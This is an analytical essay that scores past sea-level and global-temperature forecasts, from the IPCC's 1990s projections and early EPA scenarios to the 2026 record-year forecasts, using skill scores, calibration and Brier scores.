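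The sea rises partly because water expands as it warms. Warming the top 700 metres of the ocean by 0.1 °C raises the surface by about a centimetre. Most of the rest of the rise comes from the loss of ice on land, from mountain glaciers and the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica. Floating ice already displaces its own weight of water, so the loss of Arctic sea ice barely raises the sea. People also raise the sea by pumping up groundwater, much of which eventually reaches the ocean, and lower it by holding river water behind dams.

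According to the Antarctic Environments Portal, a site that summarises polar research, the expansion of warming seawater caused about 46% of sea level rise over 1993–2018, glaciers 20%, Greenland 15%, Antarctica 8% and changes in water stored on land 11%. These shares are unlikely to last, because the ice stores differ so much in size. *Warming of +1.5 °C is too high for polar ice sheets*, a 2025 review by Stokes, Bamber and colleagues, estimates that glaciers hold enough ice to raise the sea by about 32 centimetres, Greenland by 7.4 metres and Antarctica by more than 57 metres.

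For a long time, scientists could not fully account for even past sea level rise. In 2001 the IPCC's *Working Group I* report put the sum of the known contributions over the twentieth century at 0.7 millimetres a year, whereas tide gauges showed a rise of 1 to 2 millimetres a year.

### The IPCC's 1996 projection

In 1996 the IPCC projected that the sea would most likely rise by almost 8 centimetres over the next 30 years. In 2025 Torbjörn Törnqvist, Sönke Dangendorf and colleagues compared this projection with satellite measurements and found a rise of 9 centimetres, according to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*. The projection scores about 0.9 against a forecast of no change, the same baseline used for the temperature projections.

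A forecast of no change is easy to beat, since the sea had been rising for a century. Tide gauges at the time showed a rise of about 1.8 millimetres a year. Extending that rate over 30 years would have given 5.4 centimetres, which is 3.6 centimetres too little. The projection's error was about 1 centimetre, so it still scores about 0.7 against this harder baseline. "Spot on" is a little generous, because the average rate since 1993 in the data of Forster and colleagues would give about 10 centimetres in 30 years, which reduces the score against no change to about 0.8.

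Wrong guesses about emissions explain little of the error. Warrick, Le Provost and colleagues noted in the *IPCC Second Scientific Assessment* that the choice of scenario made relatively little difference to sea level in the first half of this century, because oceans and ice respond slowly to past warming. A 30-year sea-level projection is therefore closer to an unconditional prediction than a temperature projection is.

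The IPCC projected the total rise in sea level more accurately than the separate contributions to it. Törnqvist's team found that the IPCC had underestimated the ice sheets' contribution by more than 2 centimetres. The projected total was only about 1 centimetre too low, so the IPCC must have overestimated the other contributions by more than 1 centimetre combined.

The IPCC's breakdown gives a rough idea of which parts of the projection were too high. Its best estimate for 1990–2100 was 28 centimetres from expansion, 16 from glaciers, 6 from Greenland and −1 from Antarctica, where it expected snowfall to slightly exceed ice loss. The table splits the first 8 centimetres of projected rise in the same proportions, which is an assumption, and splits the observed 9 centimetres in the proportions measured over 1993–2018.

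| Contribution | Projected (cm) | Observed (cm) | Error (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion | 4.6 | 4.1 | +0.5 |
| Glaciers | 2.6 | 1.8 | +0.8 |
| Greenland | 1.0 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| Antarctica | −0.2 | 0.7 | −0.9 |
| Water stored on land | 0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Total | 8.0 | 9.0 | −1.0 |

On this estimate, the projection's overestimates of expansion and glacier melt offset more than half of its underestimates elsewhere. The real errors were probably larger, because melting builds up more slowly than expansion, and so the ice sheets' share of the projected rise was probably smaller in the early decades than over the whole period to 2100. Plaisance, who wrote Tulane's announcement, also gives Greenland's actual contribution as nearly 2 centimetres.

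Törnqvist called the result "some of the best proof" that scientists have understood climate change for decades. It shows that the IPCC foresaw a faster rise and got its size roughly right. It is much weaker evidence that scientists understood the ice sheets, and Warrick and colleagues admitted at the time that they didn't. Overestimating glacier melt can't offset underestimating ice-sheet loss for long, because the glaciers hold so little ice.

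### Why other scientists found the IPCC too low

But in two earlier comparisons, Stefan Rahmstorf of the Potsdam Institute and his colleagues found that sea level was rising faster than the IPCC had projected. In 2007 they reported that satellites had measured a rise of 3.3 millimetres a year since 1993, whereas the IPCC's central projection was below 2. In 2012 they found a rise of 3.2 millimetres a year over 1993–2011, 60% faster than the IPCC's best estimate of 2.0, and warned that its projections for the future might also be too low.

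Both results can be right because Rahmstorf tested later reports. Between 1996 and 2001, the IPCC changed its central estimate of Antarctica's contribution by 2100 from −1 to −8 centimetres, and cut the glaciers' contribution from 16 to 12. The total fell from 49 to 44 centimetres, just as the ice sheets were starting to lose ice faster. That was partly because glaciers speed up as they drain the ice sheets into the sea, which the reports of that period did not allow for, according to Josh Willis, a NASA scientist quoted in Live Science's *Rough Waters Ahead*. The IPCC argued that nobody could yet model such changes, according to Skeptical Science, and its 2007 range of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100 left them out.

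The IPCC's first report, in 1990, overestimated sea level rise. It projected about 20 centimetres by 2030 under business as usual, or 5 millimetres a year. Warrick and colleagues lowered the projection in 1996, mainly because they expected less warming.

| IPCC report | Period compared | Projected rate (mm a year) | Observed rate (mm a year) | Skill against no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1990–2025 | 5 | About 3.2 | About 0.4 |
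| 1996 | 30 years from the early 1990s | 2.6 | 3.0 to 3.4 | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| 2001 | 1993–2011 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| 2013 | 2007–2022 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 0.9 |

How well the IPCC seems to forecast sea level depends on which report is tested. Its projection looks very accurate in the 1996 report and far too cautious in the 2001 report. Against the harder baseline of 1.8 millimetres a year, the 2001 projection scores only about 0.1. Critics who say the IPCC exaggerates could cite the 1990 report.

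The 2013 IPCC report included faster ice flow in its projections. Aimée Slangen and colleagues found in *Evolution of 21st century sea-level projections from IPCC AR5 to AR6* that these projections were highly consistent with observations for 2007–2018. That is a short period, and the IPCC already had observations for the first few years of it when it published the report.

### Regional projections

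Sea level rises much faster in some places than in others, so coastal planners need more than a global average. *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations* (Camargo, Malagón-Santos and colleagues, 2026) tests the IPCC's 2013 regional projections against satellite measurements for 2007–2022.

The raw measurements differed considerably from the projections. Winds and currents pile up water in different places from year to year, but the projections average 21 models, which smooths out these variations. Camargo and colleagues therefore tried three ways of filtering the variability out of the measurements. The projections agreed with the observations, within a 90% range, over 96% of the ocean area studied when the team used the method that removed the most variability.

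The 96% result does not necessarily mean that the ranges are slightly too wide. If they were exactly right, about 90% of independent outcomes should fall inside them, but neighbouring patches of ocean are not independent. A current that warms the water off Lisbon probably also warms the water 100 kilometres away, so both patches tend to pass or fail together.

The difference this makes is easy to calculate. For $n$ independent areas, each with a 90% chance of falling inside its range, the share inside typically varies by

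$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{n}}$$

The satellite map has roughly 30,000 squares of ocean. If they were independent, the share would vary by chance by only about 0.2 percentage points, and 96% would be strong evidence that the ranges are too wide. But Camargo and colleagues also used a map that divides the oceans into 18 regions where sea level tends to vary together. With 18 independent areas, the share would vary by about 7 points, so chance could easily explain 96%. Even the 18 regions are not fully independent, because an error in the global average would affect all of them.

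The procedure also made agreement easier. Camargo and colleagues chose the best filter partly by how closely the filtered observations matched the projections. Filtering left only about 15% of the original variation, not counting the seasons, though sea level at a port still includes the variation that was removed. They also describe the agreement as an overlap between the 90% ranges of the projections and the observations, which is less demanding than requiring the observed value to fall inside the projected range. Their study supports the broad regional pattern, but it can't show whether the ranges have the right width.

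The study's projected global total, 4.0 millimetres a year, was close to the observed 3.7, but the observed contributions don't add up to that total. Ocean density and currents contributed 0.7 and added water 1.8, which leaves 1.2 millimetres a year unexplained. The 0.7 figure may be too low, since Stokes and colleagues cite about 1.4 millimetres a year from expansion alone over 2006–2018. Until the observed contributions add up, a mismatch between projection and observation in any one of them may come from measurement error.

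### What the current rate implies for 2100

Forster and colleagues put the average rate of rise at 3.40 millimetres a year since 1993 (range 3.26 to 3.54) and 3.84 since 2018 (range 3.01 to 4.67). With 75 years left after 2025, the arithmetic is

- 3.40 × 75 = 255 millimetres, or about 26 centimetres by 2100;
- 3.84 × 75 = 288 millimetres, or about 29 centimetres.

Sums like these, which sceptics sometimes present as the realistic outlook, would be forecasts only if there were a reason to expect a constant rate. The rate has been rising, from 1.69 millimetres a year in 1976–1995 to 3.37 in 1996–2015 and 3.67 in 2006–2025. The 2021 IPCC report gives a central estimate of 38 centimetres by 2100 even for its lowest emissions scenario, measured from the 1995–2014 average. Counting the roughly 7 centimetres the sea has already risen since then, the straight lines reach only 33 and 36 centimetres.

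The more recent rate is also sensitive to single years. Between 2024 and 2025 the sea rose by only 0.4 millimetres, because the end of El Niño changed where rain fell. Without that year, the rate since 2018 would be 4.4 millimetres a year, which gives 33 centimetres by 2100.

Adding an acceleration doesn't solve the problem. If the current rate is $r$ and it grows by $a$ each year, the rise after $t$ years is

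$$S = r\,t + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,t^2$$

From 1976–1995 to 2006–2025, the rate of sea level rise increased by about 0.066 millimetres a year each year. If that acceleration continued, the sea would rise 51 centimetres between 2025 and 2100. The acceleration is half as large when calculated from only the last two 20-year periods, which would give a rise of 38 centimetres. Neither extrapolation includes any physics of ice, so relying on them would be as unwise as relying on the curves that projected an ice-free Arctic by 2015.

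### The Environmental Protection Agency's early scenarios

Some scientists and officials have projected a much larger rise. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began a project on sea level rise in 1982. Titus and Barth write in *An Overview of the Causes and Effects of Sea Level Rise* that nobody had tried to forecast sea level for specific years before then.

In *Estimates of Future Sea Level Rise*, the agency's John Hoffman projected a rise of 56 centimetres by 2100 under cautious assumptions about energy, gases, warming and ice, and 345 centimetres under the least cautious ones. He thought the rise would most likely fall between two middle scenarios of 144 and 216 centimetres. It is too early to score these projections, but one of their inputs has already proved too high. Even the cautious scenario had methane increasing by 1% a year, which would have brought it to nearly 2,500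 parts per billion by 2025, compared with an actual figure of 1,936.

A later EPA report, *Greenhouse Effect, Sea Level Rise, and Coastal Wetlands* (1988), cites estimates that the sea would rise 5 to 15 inches (13 to 38 centimetres) above its level at the time by 2025. It rose between 11 and 12 centimetres, so even the lowest estimate was slightly too high, and the middle of the range was more than twice the actual rise. Critics are right to count this as a forecast that was too alarming.

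By the mid-1990s the agency had moved towards lower projections with stated probabilities. In *The Risk of Sea Level Rise* (1996), Titus and Narayanan combined the judgements of 20 researchers. They sought out both climatologists who expected trivial warming and glaciologists who feared that the West Antarctic ice sheet might collapse. They estimated a 50% chance that sea level would rise at least 45 centimetres by 2100 and a 1% chance that it would rise at least 112. They wrote that early assessments had probably overestimated the danger from West Antarctica, while recent ones might have underestimated it by not mentioning it.

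They also gave a 65% chance that the sea would rise at least 1 millimetre a year faster over the next 30 years than over the previous century. Those 30 years have just ended, and the rate rose from about 1.8 to about 3.5 millimetres a year. So this happened, although a single success can't show whether 65% was the right probability.

### Several metres within a century

In 2016, James Hansen and colleagues made the best-known claim of a multi-metre rise. They argued that ice loss might grow exponentially, because fresh meltwater traps heat below the ocean surface, and that heat melts more ice from underneath. They calculated that if the loss doubled every 10, 20 or 40 years, the sea would rise several metres in about 50, 100 or 200 years.

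The doubling time makes an enormous difference. If the ice sheets add $r_0$ millimetres a year at the start and the rate doubles every $d$ years, their total contribution after $t$ years is

$$S = \frac{r_0\,d}{\ln 2}\left(2^{t/d} - 1\right)$$

Stokes and colleagues estimate that the ice sheets added 11.9 millimetres to sea level over 2006–2018, or about 1 millimetre a year. If the ice sheets started from that rate in 2012, they would add a metre by about 2073 if the rate doubled every 10 years, by 2115 if it doubled every 20 and by 2180 if it doubled every 40.

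Some evidence supports Hansen. The ice sheets' contribution in that period was about four times what it had been in the 1990s, which is two doublings in roughly 20 years. But the loss started from nearly zero, and a small number can double quickly without continuing to do so. Measurements of total sea level can't yet distinguish ten-year doubling from 20-year doubling. The first would put the ice sheets' contribution at about 2 millimetres a year in the early 2020s and the second at 1.4, but the estimated rate of total rise since 2018 is uncertain by about 0.8 millimetres a year either way.

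A clearer test will come well before the claim is due. By 2035, the ice sheets would be adding nearly 5 millimetres a year to sea level if their contribution doubled every ten years, but only 2.2 millimetres if it doubled every twenty. The higher figure is more than the current rate of sea level rise from all sources.

### Collapsing ice cliffs

Sea level could also rise a great deal if ice collapsed at the edge of Antarctica, where floating ice shelves hold back the ice on land. Meltwater on a shelf can run into cracks and split it apart. If the shelf breaks up quickly, it may leave a cliff so tall that it collapses under its own weight, exposing another tall cliff behind it. Stokes and colleagues distinguish this from a better-established process, in which warm water makes the ice retreat over a seabed that deepens inland. The ice at the new edge is thicker, so it flows into the sea faster.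 Some scientists think this retreat has already begun in West Antarctica.

In 2016 Robert DeConto and David Pollard added collapsing ice cliffs to an ice-sheet model and found that Antarctica alone could raise the sea by more than a metre by 2100 under very high emissions. Their main evidence was that the model could reproduce the high sea levels of past warm periods, which earlier models had struggled to do. The result soon influenced official planning. Inside Climate News' *Sea Level Rise Estimate Grows Alarmingly Higher in Latest Federal Report* describes a US worst case of more than 8 feet (2.4 metres) by 2100, based partly on new Antarctic research. The federal report gave that outcome a 0.1% chance, so a smaller rise would be almost no evidence against its forecast.

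The case for cliff collapse has weakened since. In 2019 Tamsin Edwards and colleagues reanalysed the model runs and found that the model could match past sea levels without it. In 2021 DeConto, Pollard and others cut their central estimate of Antarctica's contribution to sea level rise by 2100 to about a third of a metre under the same very high emissions, partly because surface melting started later in their new climate simulations.

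Estimates of past sea level have also become less certain. Stokes and colleagues report that scientists used to think the sea peaked 6 to 9 metres above today's level during the last warm period, about 125,000 years ago, but two studies from the Bahamas put the peak at only 1 to 4 metres. A lower peak would leave less sea level rise for collapsing ice cliffs to explain. Stokes and colleagues also say there is no evidence that cliff collapse is under way, and cite a study suggesting that it might not happen this century. These concessions are more convincing because DeConto is one of the review's four authors.

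But nobody has ruled the process out, and some researchers think the IPCC's upper projections are still too low. Scimex's *Sea-level likely to rise faster than we thought* describes a Danish and Norwegian study that extrapolated from past observations and got higher figures than the IPCC's models. *Without Emissions Cuts, A Real Risk of Extreme Sea-level Rise by 2100* (2026), from the campaign group ICCI, summarises an April 2026 paper which warns that projections may be too low because ice-sheet models can't represent some processes adequately. The paper also says that governments may need to plan for at least a metre of rise this century, given current emissions trends, geopolitical instability and the lack of policies to achieve the lowest emissions scenarios.

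Agreement between models doesn't settle this either. Nauels and colleagues found that their simplified models differ widely on Antarctica but agree fairly well on ocean expansion and glaciers. That agreement is largely because the models share methods and data.

| Forecast | Claim | Mark in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffman, 1980s | 56 to 345 cm by 2100 | Not yet due |
| EPA, 1988 | 13 to 38 cm by 2025 | Miss, slightly below the range |
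| Titus and Narayanan, 1996 | 65% chance of a rise at least 1 mm a year faster over 30 years | Happened |
| Hansen and colleagues, 2016 | Several metres in about 50 to 200 years | Not yet due |
| DeConto and Pollard, 2016 | More than a metre from Antarctica by 2100 under very high emissions | Not yet due |

The last forecast may end up scored as "condition not met", because current policies point to much lower emissions than DeConto and Pollard assumed. They have since lowered their 2016 figure, but it should stay on the list. Otherwise, forecasters could avoid a miss by withdrawing a number before the date it applies to.

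## Testing whether stated probabilities matched outcomes

Titus and Narayanan gave faster sea level rise a 65% chance and it happened, but that outcome is also consistent with a forecast of 55% or 95%. Testing a forecaster's probabilities requires collecting many of them and checking, for example, whether events given a 65% chance happened about 65% of the time.

### Calibration, sharpness and the Brier score

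A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster said they would. For example, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance should occur. Many climate forecasters give a range instead of a probability. The equivalent test for ranges is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside them. Ranges stated at 90% should contain about 90% of the outcomes.

Good calibration alone doesn't make forecasts very useful. If it rains on 40% of days in some city, a forecaster who says "40%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Forecasts also need to be sharp, meaning that their probabilities are close to 0 or 100%, or their ranges are narrow. A good forecaster is as sharp as possible without losing calibration.

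The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, rewards both qualities. If $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score for one forecast is

$$B = (p - o)^2$$

A perfect forecast scores 0, a confident forecast of the wrong outcome scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Low scores are better, unlike the skill scores for temperature trends. Forecasters can't expect to gain by exaggerating. If a forecaster believes the chance is $q$ but announces $p$, the expected score is

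$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

which is lowest when $p$ equals $q$.

To show how well forecasts are calibrated, a reliability table groups them by stated probability and compares each group's average probability with the share of events that happened. The UK's Met Office has forecast the next year's global temperature since 2000, and Madge (2022), in *2023 set to be tenth consecutive year at 1°C or above*, lists its central estimates beside the outcomes up to 2022. The Met Office's recent ranges extend 0.12 °C either side of the central estimate. If outcomes follow a bell curve and 95% of them fall within such a range, the standard deviation is about 0.06 °C, and each forecast implies a probability that the coming year will be warmer than the one before.

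For 2019, for example, the central estimate was 1.18 °C above the pre-industrial level, and 2018 had come in at 1.11 °C. The difference of 0.07 °C is about 1.2 standard deviations, so the forecast implied an 88% chance of a warmer year. The outcome was 1.24 °C, so the event happened. The same arithmetic for 2001–2022, leaving out 2007 because it tied with 2006, gives this table:

| Implied chance of a warmer year | Forecasts | Average chance | Warmer years | Share |
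|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 6 | 2% | 0 | 0% |
| 11–50% | 3 | 36% | 3 | 100% |
| 51–75% | 4 | 66% | 3 | 75% |
| 76–100% | 8 | 87% | 7 | 88% |

The agreement is good except in the second row, which contains only three forecasts. The forecasts were fairly sharp, since two-thirds of them fall in the top and bottom rows. Their average Brier score is 0.13. A forecaster who knew in advance that 62% of these years would be warmer than the year before, and gave 62% as the probability every time, would have scored 0.24. The Met Office did not publish these probabilities, though, and they depend on applying the recent range to every year.

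### The forecasts for 2026

Several forecasters forecast whether 2026 would beat 2024 as the warmest year on record. In December 2025, Zeke Hausfather's central estimate for 2026 was 1.41 °C above the pre-industrial level, with a 95% range of 1.27 to 1.55 °C, according to Skeptical Science's *Zeke's 2026 and 2027 global temperature forecasts*. He thought a record was quite unlikely. By May he had raised his estimate to 1.46 °C and put the chance of a record at about 26%, according to Skeptical Science's *Higher warming predictions for 2026 and 2027* (2026). On 30 July his estimate was 1.50 °C, and he put the chance of a record at 32%.

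Hausfather reran his model with the information available in each month, and stronger forecasts of El Niño accounted for about 84% of the rise in the odds since March, Skeptical Science reported. The year had not been running hotter than he expected.

James Hansen's team made a bolder forecast on 30 April in *2026 On Track for Warmest Year* (Hansen, Kharecha and colleagues, 2026). They noted that the sea surface had been about 0.13 °C warmer than in the same months of 2023. Land warms about twice as fast as the ocean and covers 30% of the planet, so they expected all of 2026 to be 0.17 °C warmer than 2023. The record year, 2024, was only 0.11 °C warmer than 2023, leaving a margin of 0.06 °C. They said they were "willing to make the prediction" of a record but gave no probability. In the abstract they wrote only "likely", so scoring the forecast as 100% is a little harsh.

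On 3 November, Hausfather raised his estimate to 1.52 °C and the chance of a record to 67% (*State of the climate*, 2026). Three days later, the EU's Copernicus service put the chance of matching or beating 2024 at about 20%, according to Xinhua (*2026 virtually certain to exceed 1.5-degree Celsius warming threshold*, 2026). On 19 November, Rohde gave Berkeley Earth's figure of about 97% (*October 2026 Temperature Update*, 2026).

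| Forecaster | Dataset | Chance of a record | Brier score if a record | Brier score if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen, April | NASA | Scored as 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Hausfather, July | Average of six | 32% | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Hausfather, November | Average of six | 67% | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Copernicus, November | ERA5 | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Berkeley Earth, November | Berkeley Earth | 97% | 0.00 | 0.94 |

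The odds of 20% and 97% are for different questions, so they don't contradict each other. The datasets show fairly similar temperatures for 2026 but differ on how hot 2024 was. ERA5, the dataset Copernicus uses, showed especially high temperatures in 2023 and 2024, so its record is harder to beat. In July, Hausfather's model gave a 65% chance of a record in NASA's dataset, which Hansen's prediction was about, but only 13% in ERA5.

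A fairer comparison uses forecasts made in the same month for the same dataset. In July, Berkeley Earth's official update put the chance of a record in its own data at about 12%, while Hausfather's model put it at 66%. Only his model accounted for the El Niño forecast for the rest of the year. If the data show a record, the official forecast will score 0.77 and Hausfather's 0.12.

The outcome is not yet known. After November's unprecedented heat, Hausfather wrote on 2 December that 2026 was "neck and neck" with 2024 in ERA5, both at around 1.6 °C. The groups that compile the data will publish their annual figures in January and may well disagree about whether 2026 was a record.

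The result won't show whether any of these forecasters is well calibrated. An event with a 20% chance should happen one time in five, so a record in ERA5 would not prove that Copernicus had the odds wrong. Hausfather joked that his July forecast, which favoured second place but allowed for a record, would be hard to "lose spectacularly". Hansen took the greater risk and would deserve more credit if he were right, but one success could still be luck.

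A reliability table should not count monthly updates to a forecast for one year as independent cases, because they all share the same outcome. Berkeley Earth's *October 2025 Temperature Update* (2025) reports that the group gave 2025 a 6% chance of being the warmest year on record at the start of the year, 30% after an unexpectedly hot January, 38% after February and 34% after March. By October the chance was almost zero. The Brier scores for these five forecasts range from about 0 to 0.14.

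### The Met Office's annual forecasts

The Met Office's record of forecasting global temperature a year ahead is long enough to judge. Folland, Colman and colleagues (2013), in *High predictive skill of global surface temperature a year ahead*, checked the forecasts for 2000–2011, many of which they had helped to make. The correlation between forecasts and outcomes was 0.75, and the typical error was 0.07 °C. Assuming that each year would be the same as the last would have given a correlation of 0.37 and a typical error of 0.10 °C. Carbon Brief's *How the Met Office forecast a hot 2014* later found a correlation of 0.80 for the forecasts up to 2014.

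Most of the skill in forecasting year-to-year changes comes from El Niño. In hindcasts for 1951–2011, the correlation between predicted and observed changes was 0.55, but it fell to 0.23 when Folland and colleagues removed El Niño from the method. A good record of annual forecasts is therefore mainly evidence that forecasters can predict conditions in the Pacific a few months ahead.

In January 2007 the Met Office announced a 60% chance that the year would match or beat 1998, then the warmest on record, but 2007 fell well short. Folland and colleagues found that the Met Office's forecasts for 2000–2010 were too warm by 0.06 °C on average, a statistically significant bias. They attributed it mainly to gaps in observations of the fast-warming Arctic, and partly to a statistical adjustment that exaggerated the trend.

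The Met Office has since switched to an average of six datasets with better coverage, which raised its estimate of warming since pre-industrial times by about 0.08 °C, according to the Met Office's *2022 expected to continue run of world's warmest years* (2021). The old forecasts in Madge's table appear to have been raised by a similar amount, since the Met Office originally forecast 1.03 °C for 2021 and the table lists 1.11 °C. Against the new data, the warm bias in 2000–2010 disappears, and the error for 2007 shrinks from more than 0.1 °C to 0.02 °C.

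The new data make the Met Office's later forecasts look worse, which is evidence against any suspicion that it changed the data to rescue its forecasts. From 2008, when the Met Office added a climate model to its statistical methods, to 2022, 13 of the 15 years were warmer than the central estimate, one was equal and one was cooler. If the forecasts had no bias, a run that lopsided would occur by chance only about once in 1,000 attempts. The true probability is somewhat higher, because 2008 is a convenient year to start counting from. The Met Office was predicting too little warmth, though the average error in those years was only 0.05 °C.

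The large miss came in 2023, when the Met Office had forecast 1.08 to 1.32 °C and the outcome was about 1.45 °C. Adam Scaife, its head of long-range prediction, had said 2023 might not break the record because no El Niño had come before it. Hausfather's own method also missed 2023, which he called "a bit of a mystery". The only other year its hindcasts since 1970 miss is 1992, after the Pinatubo eruption.

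The 2024 outcome was within the forecast range, although people sometimes count that year as a second miss. The forecast was 1.34 to 1.58 °C, and the outcome was 1.55 °C according to the Met Office's *2026 outlook* (2025), 0.09 °C above the central estimate. The forecast for 2025 was 1.29 to 1.53 °C, and the year ended a little above 1.4 °C.

If every forecast since 2000 had a range of 0.12 °C either side, 24 of the 26 outcomes up to 2025 (92%) would fall inside. The outcome for 2000 would fall outside by a hundredth of a degree, and the outcome for 2023 by much more. That is good coverage for ranges meant to contain 90 or 95% of outcomes, but coverage doesn't reflect the size of a miss. If errors followed a bell curve with 95% of them inside the range, an error as large as the 0.25 °C in 2023 would occur less than once in 10,000 forecasts. The Met Office's ranges have been about right for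 ordinary years but have understated how far an extraordinary year could fall outside them.

### Five-year outlooks

Five-year forecasts are harder to test because fewer of their forecast periods have ended, and those periods overlap. The Met Office's *decadal forecast 2017* predicted that the average global temperature for 2018–2022 would be 0.49 to 0.79 °C above the 1981–2010 level. By Madge's figures, it was about 0.51 °C above, near the bottom of the range. The Met Office also gave about a 10% chance that one of those years would be more than 1.5 °C above the pre-industrial level, and none was.

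The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, has published a joint outlook from several forecasting centres each year since 2020. Each outlook gives the chance that at least one of five years will exceed 1.5 °C:

| Year of outlook | Period | Stated chance | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2020–2024 | 20% | Happened | 0.64 |
| 2021 | 2021–2025 | 40% | Happened | 0.36 |
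| 2022 | 2022–2026 | 48% | Happened | 0.27 |
| 2023 | 2023–2027 | 66% | Happened | 0.12 |
| 2024 | 2024–2028 | 80% | Happened | 0.04 |

All five events happened because of a single hot year, 2024, so they were not independent. If they had been, the forecasters would look underconfident, because the probabilities add up to only about 2.5 events. The odds doubled between 2020 and 2021 mainly because the forecasters adopted the warmer datasets, so the first forecast was low partly because of how past warming was measured. The Met Office's *decadal forecast 2020* still gave only about 25%, and said that the figure would soon be revised with new observations and more models.

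The WMO gave wider ranges than the Met Office, which made its forecasts easier to get right. In 2021 the WMO said that each year up to 2025 was very likely to be between 0.9 and 1.8 °C above the pre-industrial level. All five years fell within that range, including 2023, which was outside the Met Office's range. But the WMO's range was nearly four times as wide, and nobody seriously expected a year outside it.

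The forecasting centres also test their systems on hindcasts going back to 1960. These provide many more cases but are weaker evidence than real forecasts, whose outcomes will accumulate slowly. Howes (2026), in *More global temperature records likely as planet continues to heat up*, reported an 86% chance that at least one year in 2026–2030 will be warmer than 2024. Given the present El Niño, that forecast may be settled within about a year.

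### The pause that didn't come

In May 2008 Noel Keenlyside and colleagues at two German research institutes forecast in *Nature* that global temperature might not rise over the next decade. They had started a climate model from observed sea surface temperatures, hoping to predict internal variability as well as the effect of greenhouse gases. In the model, a weaker Atlantic circulation and cooler conditions in parts of the Pacific temporarily offset the warming.

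Keenlyside's team made a testable forecast that neither 2000–2010 nor 2005–2015 (each running from November to October) would be warmer on average than 1994–2004. Within days, after checking that the team meant it as a real forecast, Stefan Rahmstorf and other climate scientists who write for RealClimate offered the team a bet of €2,500 on each period. They argued that if the team thought its forecast more likely than not to be right, it should expect to make money from an even bet.

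Keenlyside's team didn't take the bet and would have lost both halves. In NASA's current record, 2000–2010 was about 0.1 °C warmer than 1994–2004, and 2005–2015 was about 0.2 °C warmer. Warming did slow in those years, so the team was right to look to the Pacific for a slowing effect, but the effect was much weaker than in the model.

The forecast complicates the usual complaint about alarmism, since here mainstream climate modellers predicted too little warming in a leading journal. It also shows what a bet adds to a forecast. "May not increase" can't be scored, whereas declining an even bet suggests, though it doesn't prove, that a forecaster's probability is below 50%. (People also turn down good bets because they dislike gambling or publicity.)

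A similar forecast did better. In 2007 Doug Smith and colleagues at the Met Office, who also started their model from the observed state of the ocean, predicted that 2014 would be 0.30 °C warmer than 2004, with a 90% range of 0.09 to 0.51 °C. The actual difference in Madge's table is 0.20 °C, which is within that range. One success and one failure are too few to show whether such methods work over a decade.

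### What the IPCC means by "likely"

The IPCC attaches probabilities to words so that readers don't have to guess what they mean. "Likely" means a chance of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. "Unlikely" means 33% or less. But David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that ordinary readers took "very likely" to mean much less than 90%, even when they had the definitions in front of them.

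The IPCC's likelihood scale is also hard to score. "Likely" covers everything from 66 to 100%, so if 95% of the IPCC's "likely" statements came true, it would have kept to its definitions but told readers less than it knew. A Brier score requires a single probability for each statement, so the result depends on whether the scorer counts "likely" as 66%, 83% or another value. Only a success rate well below 66% would clearly count against the IPCC. Distinguishing a true rate of 66% from one of 90% would take around 20 independent outcomes.

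Some of these statements can be checked fairly soon. In 2013 the IPCC said that the average global temperature for 2016–2035 would likely be 0.3 to 0.7 °C above that for 1986–2005. The first half of that period, 2016–2025, was 1.26 °C above the pre-industrial level. The IPCC now estimates that 1986–2005 was 0.69 °C above that level, so the difference so far is 0.57 °C. If warming continues at 0.27 °C per decade, the next ten years will average 0.84 °C above 1986–2005 and the full period about 0.7 °C, at the top of the range. The final figure could easily exceed the range. A "likely" range allows for a miss up to a third of the time, so even that would not show poor calibration.

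Projections to 2100 can be checked against very few outcomes, because a century has room for only about three separate 30-year climates. If the IPCC's 90% ranges are exactly right, the probability that all three outcomes will fall inside them is 0.9³, or 73%. If the ranges are much too narrow and contain only 60% of outcomes, all three will still fall inside 22% of the time. A perfect record over the whole century would therefore be only mild evidence of good calibration.

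Even three overstates the number of independent tests. If the models have the climate's sensitivity wrong, that error will push the projections for all three periods in the same direction, so they behave more like a single test. Projections for different regions share that error too, as the sea-level ranges did. Each projection also assumes a scenario, so most of the published ranges will be marked "condition not met" whatever the temperature does. The IPCC's probabilities for 2100 come from comparing models, past climates and physical reasoning. They may be good judgements, but nobody can check them by counting how many forecasts came true.

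### Experts and markets over decades

Because climate outcomes are scarce, one alternative is to examine how well people judge probabilities over long periods in other fields. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent two decades collecting forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics, and published the results in 2005. Events that the experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time, and roughly a quarter of the events they called sure to happen did not. Most of the forecasts covered only a few years.

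Tetlock, Christopher Karvetski and colleagues later examined forecasts that looked up to 25 years ahead. In 1988 and 1997 they had asked specialists and generalists to estimate the chances that certain countries would acquire nuclear weapons, and that borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. They chose these subjects because both change slowly, which should make distant forecasts easier. The specialists beat the generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy fell faster with time on borders, where expertise had given no advantage in the short run.

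The study is some of the best evidence on how people judge probabilities over decades, but it is limited. Very few countries acquired nuclear weapons in those years, so a handful of events decided the scores. None of the questions was about climate, and the results are more relevant to forecasts of future energy policy, which involve similar political judgement, than to forecasts of how much a given forcing warms the planet. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed older collections of long-range forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2019, found that most were too vague to score or gave no probabilities.

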